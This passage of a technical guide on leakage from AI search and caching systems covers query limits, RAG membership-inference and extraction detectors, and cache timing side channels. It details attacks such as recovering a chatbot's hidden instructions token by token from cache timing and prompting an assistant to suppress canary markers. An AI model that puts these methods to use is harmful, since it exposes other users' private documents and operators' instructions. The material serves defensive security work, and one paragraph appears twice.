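An operator might find that 99 percent of employees send fewer than 100 queries a day and set the limit at 100. This limit keeps a single account from overloading the server, but it isn't based on how many answers an attacker needs to reconstruct a hidden vector.

The attacks on faces give three rough estimates of that number. The table shows how long each attack would take if every account could send 100 queries a day.

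| Attack | Queries | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 50 | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Yes or no, with an image generator | 2,000 | Day 20 | Day 2 |
| Yes or no, equations only | 11,240 | Day 113 | Day 12 |

The limit delays the last attack by almost four months but doesn't affect the first, which uses half of one day's allowance. An attacker can easily split the work among ten accounts. With exact scores, no probe depends on the answer to another. With yes-or-no answers, the probes within each search for the edge of the cone have to run in order, but the attacker can use different accounts to search in different directions at the same time.

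To stop an attack that needs B queries, when the secret has to last T days and the attacker has A accounts, the daily limit L per account must satisfy

L < B / (A × T)

Suppose the company will announce the Leeds closure in 30 days and the operator wants to stop an attacker with ten accounts. The operator would have to limit each account to six queries a day to stop the 2,000-query attack, and to less than one query every six days to stop the 50-query attack. An assistant this restricted would not be useful, so the operator has to stop showing exact scores before a query limit can help.

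The operator should also leave a margin for better attacks, since the image generator alone cut the number of queries needed for the yes-or-no attack by a factor of about five. A fivefold margin lowers the limit from six queries a day to one.

Attackers with smaller aims need far fewer answers. The employee learned the subject of the Leeds memo with six queries. For membership inference, DCMI needs two queries per document and E-MIA needs up to 28. The attack in *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) needs five, according to its title. At 100 queries a day, a single account could test 50 documents with DCMI, three with E-MIA and 20 with the five-query attack.

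### What the limit counts

A query limit can apply per minute, per day, per account lifetime or per protected item. The table compares four examples.

| Limit | Attack with 50 exact scores | Attack with 11,240 yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 queries a minute per account | 5 minutes | 19 hours |
| 100 queries a day per account | First day | 113 days |
| 1,000 queries in an account's lifetime | One account is enough | Needs 12 accounts |
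| 200 answers per protected item, from all accounts together | Succeeds | Fails with any number of accounts |

Only a limit on the number of answers per item bounds the total leakage. If the system gives at most 200 yes-or-no answers about an item, those answers reveal at most 200 bits of information about it in total, regardless of how many accounts ask or how long they take. Razeghi and Rahimi mention a related method from differential privacy, which limits how much a system's outputs can reveal about any one record. The method gives each record a privacy-loss budget instead of a limit on the number of answers.

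Counting queries against each person is simple for a face login, because the user claims a specific identity with each attempt. A search compares every query with every document, so counting every comparison would soon use up every document's allowance. The operator could instead count a query against a document only when it scores above the threshold or slightly below it. Near misses have to count because they make up about half the queries an attacker uses to find the boundary between acceptance and rejection.

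A limit on how often each item can be used hurts honest users when many of them need the same item. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical chatbot that draws on private patient records. If a record about a common illness helps to answer 40 questions a day, a limit of 200 answers is reached in five days, and the chatbot then has to answer without that record. Renewing the limit every month would allow up to 2,400 answers a year, with no fixed bound on the total.

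A person who logs in with their face three times a day would reach a limit of 200 answers in less than ten weeks. Enrolling again with a new photo would not justify resetting the limit, because the new vector would be close to the old one. A content filter can't have this kind of limit, since every message tests the same threshold.

The staff assistant is an easier case because it doesn't need to count answers to people who are allowed to open the document, and other employees rarely have a legitimate need for feedback about it.

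### Lockouts and how people abuse them

A lockout blocks further attempts after too many have been made. In *SoK*, Nakra, Wu and Wong (2024) recommend one for systems that recognize genuine products by the microscopic texture of their paper packaging. They expect it to hinder hill climbing and to stop attackers from collecting enough input-output pairs to train an imitation of the system.

A query limit should count all attempts, including successful ones. Many login systems instead lock after several failures in a row and reset the count after a success. If a face login allows five failures and has a false match rate of 0.1 percent, a stranger has about a 0.5 percent chance of being accepted before the lockout. The rule therefore works well against someone looking for a first accepted face, but it does little against an attacker who already has one. While searching for the edge of the cone,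 that attacker can reset the count by submitting the accepted vector after every four failures.

Lockouts also let people deny service to others. If five failures close a person's login for 15 minutes, anyone who knows the account name can keep the owner out all day with 480 attempts. Blocking the sender instead of the target avoids this, but an attacker can then continue from another account. One compromise is to block the sender first and, when the total for the target gets too high, ask for a second form of identification instead of closing the login.

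The limit per item has the same weakness. A malicious user could use up a patient record's 200 answers in one morning, and the chatbot could no longer use the record to answer anyone else. If each account could use only ten of the 200, the attacker would need 20 accounts to use them all. In the staff assistant, a lockout can switch off feedback about restricted documents while ordinary search keeps working.

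### Detecting a series of similar queries

A stateful detector remembers earlier queries. Researchers developed such detectors for image classifiers, where an attacker changes a picture in small steps until the classifier mislabels it. These attacks produce long series of almost identical pictures.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes an early version:

1. Save each user's queries for a limited period, as vectors that place similar images close together.
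2. For each new query, compute the average distance to its nearest neighbours among that user's earlier queries.
3. Flag the query if the average is below a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold so that it would flag 0.1 percent of the images in the training set if they arrived in random order.

*Blacklight* (2020) reported that this detector caught only a small share of the queries in an attack, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could get past it. Blacklight compares short codes, or fingerprints, computed from each query. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reported that Blacklight reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0 percent.

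Those results did not hold against attackers who adapted. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng and Hooda, 2023) describes an attack that first sends queries to learn how the detector behaves, then uses what it learned to avoid rejection. This raised the success rate against recent detectors from almost 0 to almost 100 percent on several datasets. The attacker could use the detector's rejections as a yes-or-no oracle for its threshold. An operator can make this harder by not telling users when a detector has flagged them.

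*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) identifies two problems with comparing a new query to earlier ones one at a time. Honest queries are sometimes very similar by chance, and an adaptive attacker can adjust the size of each change to stay just outside the similarity threshold.

Looking for near-duplicate queries should make the search for the edge of a cone easy to detect. With a similarity threshold of 0.8, successive probes differ by less than a tenth of a degree after ten halvings. An attacker with 20 accounts could send the first probe of every search from one account, the second from another, and so on, which would hide the near-duplicates from a detector that checks each account separately. A detector that stores all queries about the same face, regardless of account, would still find them.

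Attacks that use exact scores don't send near-duplicate queries. The most efficient probes, the principal components, are perpendicular, so any two have a cosine of 0. A check for implausible inputs might catch these probes because they don't resemble the vectors of real faces, but an attacker can use random real faces instead, which takes about ten extra queries.

Honest use can also look like an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of still images from a security camera, which are naturally similar. In document search, people often reword a question until they find what they want, like the employee who went from "office moves" to "office closures" and then added "in Leeds".

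### Detecting inputs close to a threshold

Another method flags accounts that send many inputs close to a decision threshold. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* points out that, with image classifiers, an attacker whose inputs have reached the threshold is probably already close to success. This weakness matters less when the attacker wants to reconstruct a vector, because that requires hundreds of points on the threshold.

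In a search with 20 halvings and a threshold of 0.8, the last 16 probes all lie within about 2.3 degrees of the edge. For a 512-dimensional vector, that is 8,192 of the 10,240 queries, or 80 percent. If only 5 percent of an honest user's inputs fall in this range, an attacker is easy to tell apart from an honest user after 100 queries. The attacker could add unrelated queries to lower the share, but bringing it down to 10 percent would increase the total to 81,920. So even if the attacker evades the detector, the attack takes eight times as many queries, which matters if there is also a query limit.

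Rahimi and colleagues recommend detecting sequences of queries that search for the boundary, but they did not test their attacks against a system that does this. Such detection can't catch an attack that uses exact scores, because that attack doesn't need to approach the threshold.

### Unusual similarities in RAG

Membership inference often takes only a few queries, so a detector can't wait for a long series of them. Choi and colleagues designed a detector called Mirabel that checks each query separately, using the similarities the search has already computed between the query and every document.

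An ordinary question is usually somewhat similar to several documents, whereas a query written from a stored document is often far more similar to that document than to any other. Mirabel sets aside the highest similarity and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rest. It then estimates how high the maximum of n similarities would normally be and flags the query if the actual maximum exceeds

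τ = μ + σ√(2 ln n) + cσ / √(2 ln n)

The constant c depends on the false-alarm rate the operator accepts and is about 2.97 for a rate of 5 percent. With 10,000 documents, a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is about 0.55. A question whose best match scores 0.50 passes, while one that copies half a document and scores 0.85 does not.

When Mirabel flags a query, it removes the matching document and lets the assistant answer from the others. Refusing to answer would confirm that the document is in the collection, because Mirabel is meant to flag only queries whose target is there.

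Choi and colleagues tested Mirabel on three collections of medical and scientific texts. One attack prompted the assistant with the first half of a document to get the rest, and another prompted it to fill in words removed from a document. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Collection | Half a document: detected | Half a document: false alarms | Missing words: detected | Missing words: false alarms |
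|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 100% | 31% | 100% | 31% |
| SCIDOCS | 99.2% | 29% | 100% | 29% |
| TREC-COVID | 93.0% | 17% | 99.0% | 0% |

The false-alarm rates cover both honest questions and attacks on documents that were not in the collection, so they are not exact rates for honest users. Most are still far above the 5 percent target, so an operator could not suspend accounts on this evidence. The rates may be high because a good question often has one document that answers it unusually well.

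Hiding one document does less harm. On a set of general-knowledge questions, it cut the share of searches with the answer among the top five results from 22.2 to 17.2 percent, but the share of correct answers only from 27.2 to 25.3 percent.

*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that is harder to detect. It asks natural questions that are difficult to answer without the document. Choi and colleagues tested it with 30 questions per document. When they instructed GPT-4o to look for malicious queries, it caught at least 96 percent of those from the other two attacks but no more than 1.6 percent of these questions. Mirabel reduced the attack's average accuracy from 84.6 to 53.4 percent, where guessing would give 50. It works here because it relies on how closely a query matches the collection and doesn't need to recognize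 suspicious wording.

### Markers that reveal copied passages

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CanaryRAG, a system that detects users trying to make an assistant copy out its documents. It inserts meaningless marker strings into the retrieved passages. A normal answer should not contain these strings, so the system stops any answer in which one appears.

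An attacker can tell the assistant to leave out strange strings, including CanaryRAG's markers. CanaryRAG therefore runs a second copy of the query in parallel, with an added instruction to output the markers. If too few appear in the second output, the user's query has probably suppressed them.

The system detected 99.2 percent of ordinary attacks. In two tests with attackers who tried to evade it, it detected 94.1 and 95.6 percent of attacks, but 51.8 and 23.4 percent without the second run. It wrongly flagged 0.08 to 0.15 percent of honest queries. The amount of computation nearly doubled, though the response time hardly changed.

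Even a false-alarm rate of 0.15 percent is too high to suspend an account after a single alarm. An employee who sends 20 queries on each of 250 working days would cause seven or eight false alarms a year. If the operator waits for three alarms within 100 queries, an honest user reaches that threshold in about 1 of every 2,000 blocks of 100 queries, while most attackers reach it within four queries. The 1-in-2,000 figure assumes that false alarms are independent, but someone whose job requires a particular kind of question may trigger them repeatedly.

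CanaryRAG does not address attacks that recover a vector from scores or test whether a document is present. Xie and colleagues exclude membership inference and side channels, and an attacker who only reads scores doesn't need to make the assistant copy anything.

### What limits and detectors miss

How well a per-account limit protects depends on how hard it is to get another account. A company can ensure that each employee has only one, but a public service with free registration may give one person hundreds. Checking identities doesn't stop users from working together. Five employees who each collect ten exact scores for the Leeds memo can combine them into 50 equations, because all the scores concern the same vector.

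Slow probing avoids daily limits and detectors that keep only a short history. At ten queries a day, the attack with 50 exact scores takes five days and the 2,000-query attack takes 200 days. A detector that keeps 30 days of history would never hold more than 300 of those 2,000 queries. The longest attack would take about three years, which is too slow to reveal the Leeds closure before it becomes public, but could still be useful against face data because a person's face changes little in that time.

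Query limits also don't cover work an attacker does on their own copy of the embedding model, such as turning a recovered vector into text. The attacker can also test probes against a copy of a near-duplicate detector and send only those that pass. Mirabel is harder to imitate because its threshold depends on the similarities to the whole collection, although an attacker with similar public documents could estimate the threshold.

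The attacker can also test probes against a copy of a near-duplicate detector and send only those that pass. Mirabel is harder to imitate because its threshold depends on the similarities to the whole collection, but an attacker with similar public documents could estimate the threshold.

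## Making response times uniform

An application that hides every score can still give graded feedback through its response times, mainly because of shared caches. An operator can prevent this by delaying the fast replies, but users then lose most or all of the speed they gained from the cache.

### How time replaces a score

A semantic cache returns a stored answer in well under a second, whereas a language model may need several seconds to write a new one. Anyone who times the reply can therefore tell a cache hit from a miss, and so learn whether any earlier query was similar enough to the new one to exceed the cache's threshold.

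A prefix cache gives finer feedback because the reply comes sooner when more opening tokens match. Suppose a manager has just asked the staff assistant to "draft a letter to staff about closing the Leeds office". If an employee then tries "draft a letter to customers", the assistant can skip processing the first four words. With "draft a letter to staff about closing the York office", it can skip the first eight. The opening words must match exactly, so "write to staff about the Leeds closure" saves no time, even though it means the same thing.

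A few matching words save very little time. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimated that a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 0.45 milliseconds to process one token, or about 0.0002 milliseconds if the token is in the cache. Long matches are much easier to detect. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that cache hits cut the time to the first token by 7 percent for prompts of 1,024 tokens and by 67 percent for prompts of 150,000 tokens or more. DeepSeek (2024) reported a drop from 13 seconds to half a second for a prompt of about 128,000 tokens. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the gap between hits and misses grows with the size of the model and shrinks when the server is busy.

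### The Early Bird study

Song and colleagues say they were the first to reveal the semantic-cache channel. They tested it on a local chatbot that used GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache with a default similarity threshold of 0.8. The attacker wanted to know whether anyone had asked about treating a particular person for a particular illness, such as Alice for heart disease. In each round, the victim sent four decoys and one such request, whose wording varied. The attacker then sent up to five probes and counted a single fast reply as a match.

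| What the victim's request contained | Judged a match after 1 probe | Judged a match after 5 probes |
|---|---|---|
| The right name and illness | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| The right name, another illness | 11.6% | 15.2% |
| Another name, the right illness | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Something unrelated | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Song and colleagues report an average false-positive rate of 4.5 to 5.6 percent, but half of the decoys in that average were unrelated requests. An attacker who already knows that Alice is ill and wants to learn which illness she has would be wrong more often, because a request about her diabetes looks like one about her heart disease about 15 percent of the time.

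They also used a prefix cache to recover a chatbot's hidden instructions one token at a time. The chatbot ran on SGLang, open-source software for serving language models, and the attacker could send prompts to the same server directly.

1. Send the chatbot an ordinary message, so that its instructions enter the cache.
2. Let a language model trained on similar instructions suggest the next token.
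3. Send the text recovered so far with the suggested token added, then the same text with a rare token that is sure to miss, and compare the two times.
4. Repeat the comparison ten times. If more than five comparisons indicate a hit, keep the token; otherwise try another one.

With a single measurement, the attack recognized 88 percent of hits and mistook 10 percent of misses for hits. With ten measurements, it recognized 99 percent of hits and mistook 0.3 percent of misses. Each recovered token took 5.57 guesses on average, and each guess took 20 requests, so the attack needed about 111 requests per token. It rarely recovered a whole set of instructions. On the 100 targets where it did best, out of 200, it recovered an average of 11.58 tokens, and the longest recovered text was 81 tokens.

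For the third experiment, which ran over the internet, Song and colleagues built an application that summarized PDF files with DeepSeek's model and sent all its users' requests through one DeepSeek account. The attacker had 200 documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and wanted to know which ones another user had uploaded. Using one query per document and no scores, the attacker treated every reply within two seconds as a hit and inferred membership with 89 percent accuracy and a 5 percent false-positive rate.

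Recovering unknown text from a commercial service is much harder. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, could not reliably detect one additional matching token on real services. They thought the token-by-token attacks were unlikely to be a practical threat at the time, because those attacks ran without network delays and relied on clearing the cache.

### What has changed since 2024

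On 29 August 2024, Song and colleagues found signs of prefix caching at seven of eleven commercial services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They compared first requests with repeats, a test that can show that a service reuses prefixes but not that it shares them between customers. Gu and colleagues tested for sharing in September and October by using separate accounts. They found caching at eight of 17 providers and sharing between customers at seven, including OpenAI, where they found it in the embedding service but not the chat model. After they reported this, at least five providers made changes, and OpenAI fixed its embedding service.

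OpenAI now states that different organizations never share a cache, as does Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. That does not protect users from each other when they all share an application's account, as they did in the one that summarized PDF files. DeepSeek has since let applications attach a user identifier to each request, and it keeps those users' caches apart, according to its *Rate Limit & Isolation*. OpenAI offers a similar key and recommends it against "cache-hit probing across users". The developer has to set the identifier or key.

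Prefix caches at these services also give coarser feedback than the one in the SGLang experiment. OpenAI caches only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens on its recent models, and Anthropic's minimum is between 512 and 4,096 tokens, depending on the model. According to DeepSeek's *Context Caching*, a request hits only if it matches a complete stored unit. An attacker can still check whether someone uploaded a known document, but can't work out an unknown prompt word by word if a partial match saves no time.

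Song and colleagues had suggested a small version of this, in which requests share cached text only in units of several tokens. In a simulation, increasing the unit from one token to four reduced the share of tokens recovered from 91.5 to 49.0 percent and raised the average number of queries per token from 215 to 471. For semantic caches, they proposed replacing names, email addresses and other personal details with placeholders before the similarity search. This added about 6 milliseconds to a reply of 140 milliseconds, but they did not measure how well the attack worked afterwards. An attacker could no longer use the cache to connect Alice with heart disease, but could still learn that somebody had asked about heart disease.

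### A fixed release time

The simplest way to hide a cache hit is to hold every answer until a fixed time after the request. Suppose the staff assistant uses a semantic cache and receives 1,000 requests, of which 300 are hits that take 0.2 seconds each. Of the 700 misses, 350 take 2 seconds each, 280 take 3 seconds, 63 take 5 seconds and 7 take 9 seconds. These figures are invented, but the large gap between hits and misses and the few very slow answers are typical.

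| Policy | Average wait | Misses that arrive after the fixed time |
|---|---|---|
| Cache without delays | 1.98 s | – |
| No cache | 2.74 s | – |
| Release at 3 seconds | 3.17 s | 10% |
| Release at 5 seconds | 5.03 s | 1% |
| Release at 9 seconds | 9.00 s | None |

Every fixed time in the table makes users wait longer than they would with no cache. The operator still benefits, because the model generates only 700 answers instead of 1,000.

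A late answer reveals a miss, since hits are never late. If the system releases answers at 3 seconds, one in ten misses is late. Repeated on-time answers are therefore evidence of a hit. If 29 independent probes about the same question were all misses, the probability that every answer would arrive on time is below 5 percent (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). With release at 5 seconds, it takes 299 probes to bring that probability below 5 percent. Replacing late answers with an error message doesn't help, because only misses would produce the error.

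Gu and colleagues suggest delaying only the hits, so that they look like misses. In the example, the assistant would draw a delay for each hit at random from the times that misses take, including the occasional 9 seconds. The average wait is then 2.74 seconds, the same as without a cache. The delays have to imitate misses accurately, however, and misses take longer for long prompts and on busy servers, so a delay based on last night's measurements may be too short this morning.

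*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tried to match the distribution of misses in this way but found that differences among the slowest answers remained detectable. The system therefore holds the first token until about the 97th percentile of recent miss times. It estimates this time from the prompt's length and updates the estimate as the load changes. About 3 percent of misses still arrive later. In tests with three published attacks on prefix caches, Mirage reduced the attackers' success almost to the level of guessing.

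Mirage saves time for honest users by padding only when someone appears to be probing. Its main configuration leaves the first request after a sensitive prefix unpadded and starts padding when the same user tries a second continuation. This works against an attacker who has to try many continuations. But an attacker who has a copy of a document and wants to know whether another customer submitted it needs only the first request. Since Mirage counts each logged-in user separately, an attacker with 20 accounts should also get 20 unpadded requests. Yan and Zhang offer a stricter setting that pads the first request too.

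### A few permitted release times

An operator can reduce the wait by allowing several release times and sending each answer at the first one after it is ready. With m release times, the timing of n answers reveals at most n × log₂(m) bits.

This limit is not enough by itself. If the staff assistant releases answers at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, every hit goes out at 1 second and every miss goes out later. Five possible release times could reveal up to 2.3 bits, and the attacker needs only one bit to tell a hit from a miss. The first release time has to be late enough that most misses are ready by then. With releases at 3, 6 and 12 seconds, the average wait is 3.25 seconds, and an answer's timing reveals only about 0.04 bits about whether it was a hit.

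Older research on timing attacks gives a much tighter limit on what leaks over a long series of answers. Askarov, Zhang and Myers published a scheme called predictive mitigation in 2010, and *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) describes how it works. The system uses only non-secret information to predict when an answer will be ready, and releases the answer at that time. Information leaks only when the answer is not ready by then, in which case the system switches to a longer prediction for that answer and later ones.

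Suppose the assistant predicts 3 seconds, then 6, then 12, and never returns to a shorter time. Over 1,000 answers, an observer can see at most two changes. That allows 501,501 possible sequences of response times, so the timing reveals at most about 19 bits in total. If the assistant chose freely among the three times for each answer, the limit would be 1,585 bits.

Under this scheme, one slow answer delays all later ones. In the example, one request in 143 takes 9 seconds, after which everyone waits 12 seconds. The operator can reset the wait to 3 seconds every hour, but each reset allows more information to leak. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* also argues that the scheme slows down a system even when most of its timing differences have nothing to do with a secret.

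An operator can instead decide how much delay is acceptable and look for the release times that leak least within that limit. *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (Tizpaz-Niari, Černý and Trivedi, 2019) proves that finding the best fixed assignment of release times is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but it gives an efficient algorithm for a restricted set of solutions.

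### Random delays

Adding a random delay to every answer makes a single measurement less reliable, but an attacker can average many measurements. If hits and misses differ by Δ and the random delay has a standard deviation of σ, the attacker needs about

n = (2 × 1.645 × σ / Δ)²

independent measurements to tell them apart with a 5 percent error each way. The number 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, which has 5 percent of its values more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The attacker puts the dividing line halfway between the two averages. For a gap of 50 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, n is about 173. Doubling the noise to 400 milliseconds raises it to about 693.

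The delay also has to be positive, because the server can't send an answer before it is ready. If the delay is equally likely to have any length between 0 and 693 milliseconds, its standard deviation is 200 milliseconds, and users wait an extra 346 milliseconds on average, which is seven times the gap the delay is supposed to hide.

An attacker can also get past this kind of delay with fewer than 173 measurements. If nothing else affects the timing, only a hit can produce a reply in the fastest 50 milliseconds of the range. This happens for 7.2 percent of hits, so 40 measurements of a hit give the attacker a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one reply that is too fast to be a miss. Noise that tapers off smoothly prevents this shortcut, but the attacker can still average it out.

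### When the attacker's own probe enters the cache

All these numbers depend on the measurements being independent, which is often not the case with a cache. To test whether a prompt is in the cache, the attacker has to send it, and the system may then store it. As Gu and colleagues point out, the next fast reply may come from the attacker's own probe. For a question that the victim asked only once, the first measurement may be the only useful one.

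The attacker can clear the cache by filling it with irrelevant requests. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, this took 15 requests and about five seconds for SGLang, and 1,000 requests for GPTCache. But clearing the cache also removes the victim's entry. If the target is a chatbot's instructions, any message to the chatbot puts them back, so the attacker can repeat the measurement. At five seconds per repeat, 173 measurements would take about 14 minutes. The attacker can't do this with another user's question about an illness, because they can't make that user ask it again.

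With a semantic cache, the attacker can send differently worded probes that are each similar to the victim's likely question but not to one another. Song and colleagues chose five such probes. Searching for the edge of a cone would be harder because the probes become almost identical. After the first miss, the cache stores an entry for that probe, and the next probe hits this entry rather than one left by the victim.

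### What remains visible after the first token

Many applications stream answers, showing each token as soon as the model produces it. If the operator delays only the first token, the model keeps producing more in the meantime. Suppose the first token of a hit is ready at 0.2 seconds, the application holds it until 1 second, and the model produces another token every 40 milliseconds. Twenty more tokens are then waiting and all arrive at once, while a miss whose first token is ready at 1 second has no such burst.

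Yan and Zhang avoid this by delaying every token by the same amount, here 0.8 seconds. A semantic cache has the whole answer ready immediately, so the application instead has to send it at the speed the model would have written it. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) mentions a simpler option, turning off streaming. Users then wait for the complete answer, and the total time can still differ between hits and misses.

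The content of an answer can also reveal a cache hit. A semantic cache may return text that the model wrote for somebody else, so an unexpected length or an answer to a slightly different question is evidence of an earlier query. Numerical output can differ too. When Gu and colleagues sent the same text to OpenAI's embedding model several times, the numbers in fast replies differed slightly from those in most of the slow ones. The differences were only about 0.0001 to 0.00001 per coordinate, but anyone could see them without measuring time.

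Some services report cache hits directly. OpenAI's API returns the number of cached tokens with each answer, and Anthropic and DeepSeek have similar fields. In an example from OpenAI's announcement of prompt caching, 1,920 of a prompt's 2,006 tokens came from the cache. The count is graded feedback without noise. Gu and colleagues could not detect hits on DeepSeek from response times, but the usage field confirmed them.

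Delays are pointless if an application's users share a cache and the application passes these fields on to them. Removing the fields may not be enough, because cached tokens are also cheaper. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for them on most recent models and a twentieth on some. If a reseller passes this discount on, its customers can detect a hit from the bill or from a change in their remaining credit. To prevent this, the reseller would have to charge the same price for hits and misses.

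### The effect on other requests

A cache hit also speeds up unrelated requests waiting behind it. Suppose a hit saves 60 milliseconds on the first of several requests in a server's queue. The server starts the second request 60 milliseconds earlier, so that request and every one behind it finish earlier too. If the application delays the first answer to hide the hit, the others still arrive early.

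Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, turned this into an attack. The attacker sends a burst of short requests with the probe among them, ignores the probe's own reply, and uses the timing of the other requests to tell whether the probe was a hit. Sun and Xiao tested the attack mainly on vLLM, another widely used program for serving language models. On an otherwise idle server, a hit on 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind the probe finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. One probe gives many measurements at once, which helps when a second probe would find only the attacker's own entry in the cache.

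Sun and Xiao score an attack by the rate at which the attacker correctly reports a hit minus the rate at which they wrongly report one. With traffic recorded from a real service and the server at up to half its capacity, a single probe scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. The attack still scored 0.96 to 0.99 against defences that delayed only hits. Reducing the score to 0.1 on an idle server required random delays averaging 9 to 16 times the time a hit saves, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer.

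The attack has to fit into a gap between other customers' requests. For a text of 1,024 tokens with the server at half capacity, it took 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds. A strict limit on requests per second would make this harder, although an attacker can divide the burst among a few accounts. If a service spreads requests across many servers without regard to what each has cached, a probe tests only the server that receives it.

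Mirage does not seem to close this channel. It delays answers after the model has produced them and lets the processor continue with other requests at full speed, so those requests still finish earlier after a hit.

Sun and Xiao describe a way to hide hits completely on a single server. The operator simulates how the queue would run without hits between customers and releases every answer at the simulated time. But the operator can only estimate how long the skipped work would have taken, so on a busy server it has to add a safety margin to every processing step that might contain a hit.

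They also prove that a shared cache cannot give users faster responses without leaking information. Any speedup a customer notices from another customer's cached text reveals that the text was there. With perfectly uniform times, only the operator benefits from sharing, through lower computing costs. Users can get faster responses without this leak only from their own earlier requests, which requires separate caches.

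## Separating customers' indexes and caches

Rounding, query limits and delays reduce what a reply reveals about other customers' data. Separation keeps that data out of the computation that produces the reply. If a search uses only documents the customer may read, and a cache returns only text the same customer sent earlier, other customers' data cannot affect the reply. Operators still share indexes and caches to save money, and some designs only appear to separate customers.

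### Filtering before and after scoring

Many services search one index for all customers and only afterwards remove the documents that the searching customer isn't allowed to open. Wang and colleagues call this practice the industry standard. Before the forbidden documents are removed, they may have taken places among the best matches and, in keyword search, changed the weight of each search term.

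Checking permissions before the search picks its best matches keeps other customers' documents from taking places in the results, but their documents still affect the word weights. Wang and colleagues showed this on their own installation of Elasticsearch, the search software that GitHub used, with two customers, Alice and Bob. Every document carried its owner's name, and each search covered only the customer's own documents. Alice added a document with a unique word and noted its score for that word. When Bob added a document with the same word, the score of Alice's document fell, and it kept falling as Bob added more. The score returned to its original value after the researchers deleted Bob's documents.

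The software still works this way. Elastic lists the problem among the security limitations of version 8.8 and repeats in its current documentation that the rules about who may read a document do not affect the index statistics used for scoring. Elastic also warns that users can count how many of the documents they cannot read contain a given term.

Elasticsearch's vector search does not have this leak, but a ranking that combines vector and keyword search does, because it includes the keyword scores. An operator who uses another product can repeat the Alice and Bob test in a few minutes.

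Many vector databases save time by following links between neighbouring vectors instead of comparing the query with every vector. If customers share an index, other customers' vectors can influence which links a search follows, and so which of a customer's own passages it finds. This may be a weakness, but Wang and colleagues studied only keyword search, so their results do not show whether an attacker could exploit it.

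| Design | What another customer's document can change |
|---|---|
| Score everything, then remove forbidden documents | The number of results, their scores and their order |
| Check permissions first, but use statistics from the whole index | Scores and order |
| Check permissions first and use public statistics | Neither scores nor order |
| Separate index for each customer | Neither scores nor order |

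### Separate indexes and separate statistics

A separate index for each customer is the simplest solution. When Wang and colleagues reported their attack, Elastic suggested this for small services but admitted that it might be too expensive for large ones. Some large Elasticsearch installations do have separate indexes, after careful tuning.

Separate indexes may also give worse results to customers with few documents. In an index of 20 documents, an ordinary word such as "regarding" may occur only once and so get as much weight as a secret project name. A larger collection would show that the word is common.

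Büttcher and Clarke, who first described the leak, proposed keeping the shared index but computing the statistics separately for each user. A component between the query processor and the index counts only the documents the user may read. The user gets the same scores as with a separate index, and has the same problem with small collections. Later researchers sped this up by computing parts of each user's view in advance. These designs were all meant for file search on a single computer. In a large cloud service, every part of the index would have to store permissions, which takes a lot of space.

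Elastic also suggested putting sensitive terms in fields that don't affect the ranking. This protects those terms, but the operator first has to recognize them in other people's documents.

### Relevance statistics from public documents

Wang and colleagues proposed two ways to compute the statistics from public documents only. In the first, called public-corpus DFs (document frequencies), the operator counts terms in a separate public collection and uses these counts for every customer, leaving the scoring formula otherwise unchanged. A term that never occurs in the public collection gets a count of one. With a million public documents, the code name "Bluewren" from the earlier example scores 1 + ln(1,000,000/2) = 14.12, however many other customers have used it.

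The second method, blind DFs, suits a service such as GitHub that holds both public and private documents. The index marks each document as public or private, and only public documents change the counts. This method needs no preparation, but its extra storage grows with the number of documents, while storage for public-corpus DFs grows only with the number of different terms. The index also has to reduce the counts when somebody makes a public document private.

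Wang and colleagues built and tested the first method. They searched about 530,000 documents from a standard research collection, using 150 queries for which people had already judged the relevant results. They ran each query twice, once with the collection's own statistics and once with statistics from the Enron emails, about 540,000 public documents from a former energy company.

| Measure | Own statistics | Enron statistics |
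|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision, TF-IDF | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Mean average precision, BM25 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Relevant results among the top five, TF-IDF | 43% | 43% |
| Relevant results among the top five, BM25 | 44% | 43% |

Changing the statistics made almost no difference to mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top, even though business emails have little in common with a general research collection. Searches took about 1 percent longer. Statistics for all of English Wikipedia, which has 14.5 million different terms, would take up about 250 MB, which fits in a server's memory.

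The result comes from one collection of English prose, and Wang and colleagues do not know whether it holds for program code. They also point out that search quality was low to begin with, so a better-tuned search engine might lose more. A company's own vocabulary could also distort the rankings. If the company's name appears in all its documents but not in the public collection, the search treats it as an extremely rare term and favours documents that repeat it.

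An operator who adopts the method has to replace every shared statistic, including the average document length that BM25 uses, with one computed from public data. The permission check still has to come before the search picks its best matches, because public statistics don't stop a forbidden document from taking one of the five places.

### A separate cache for each customer

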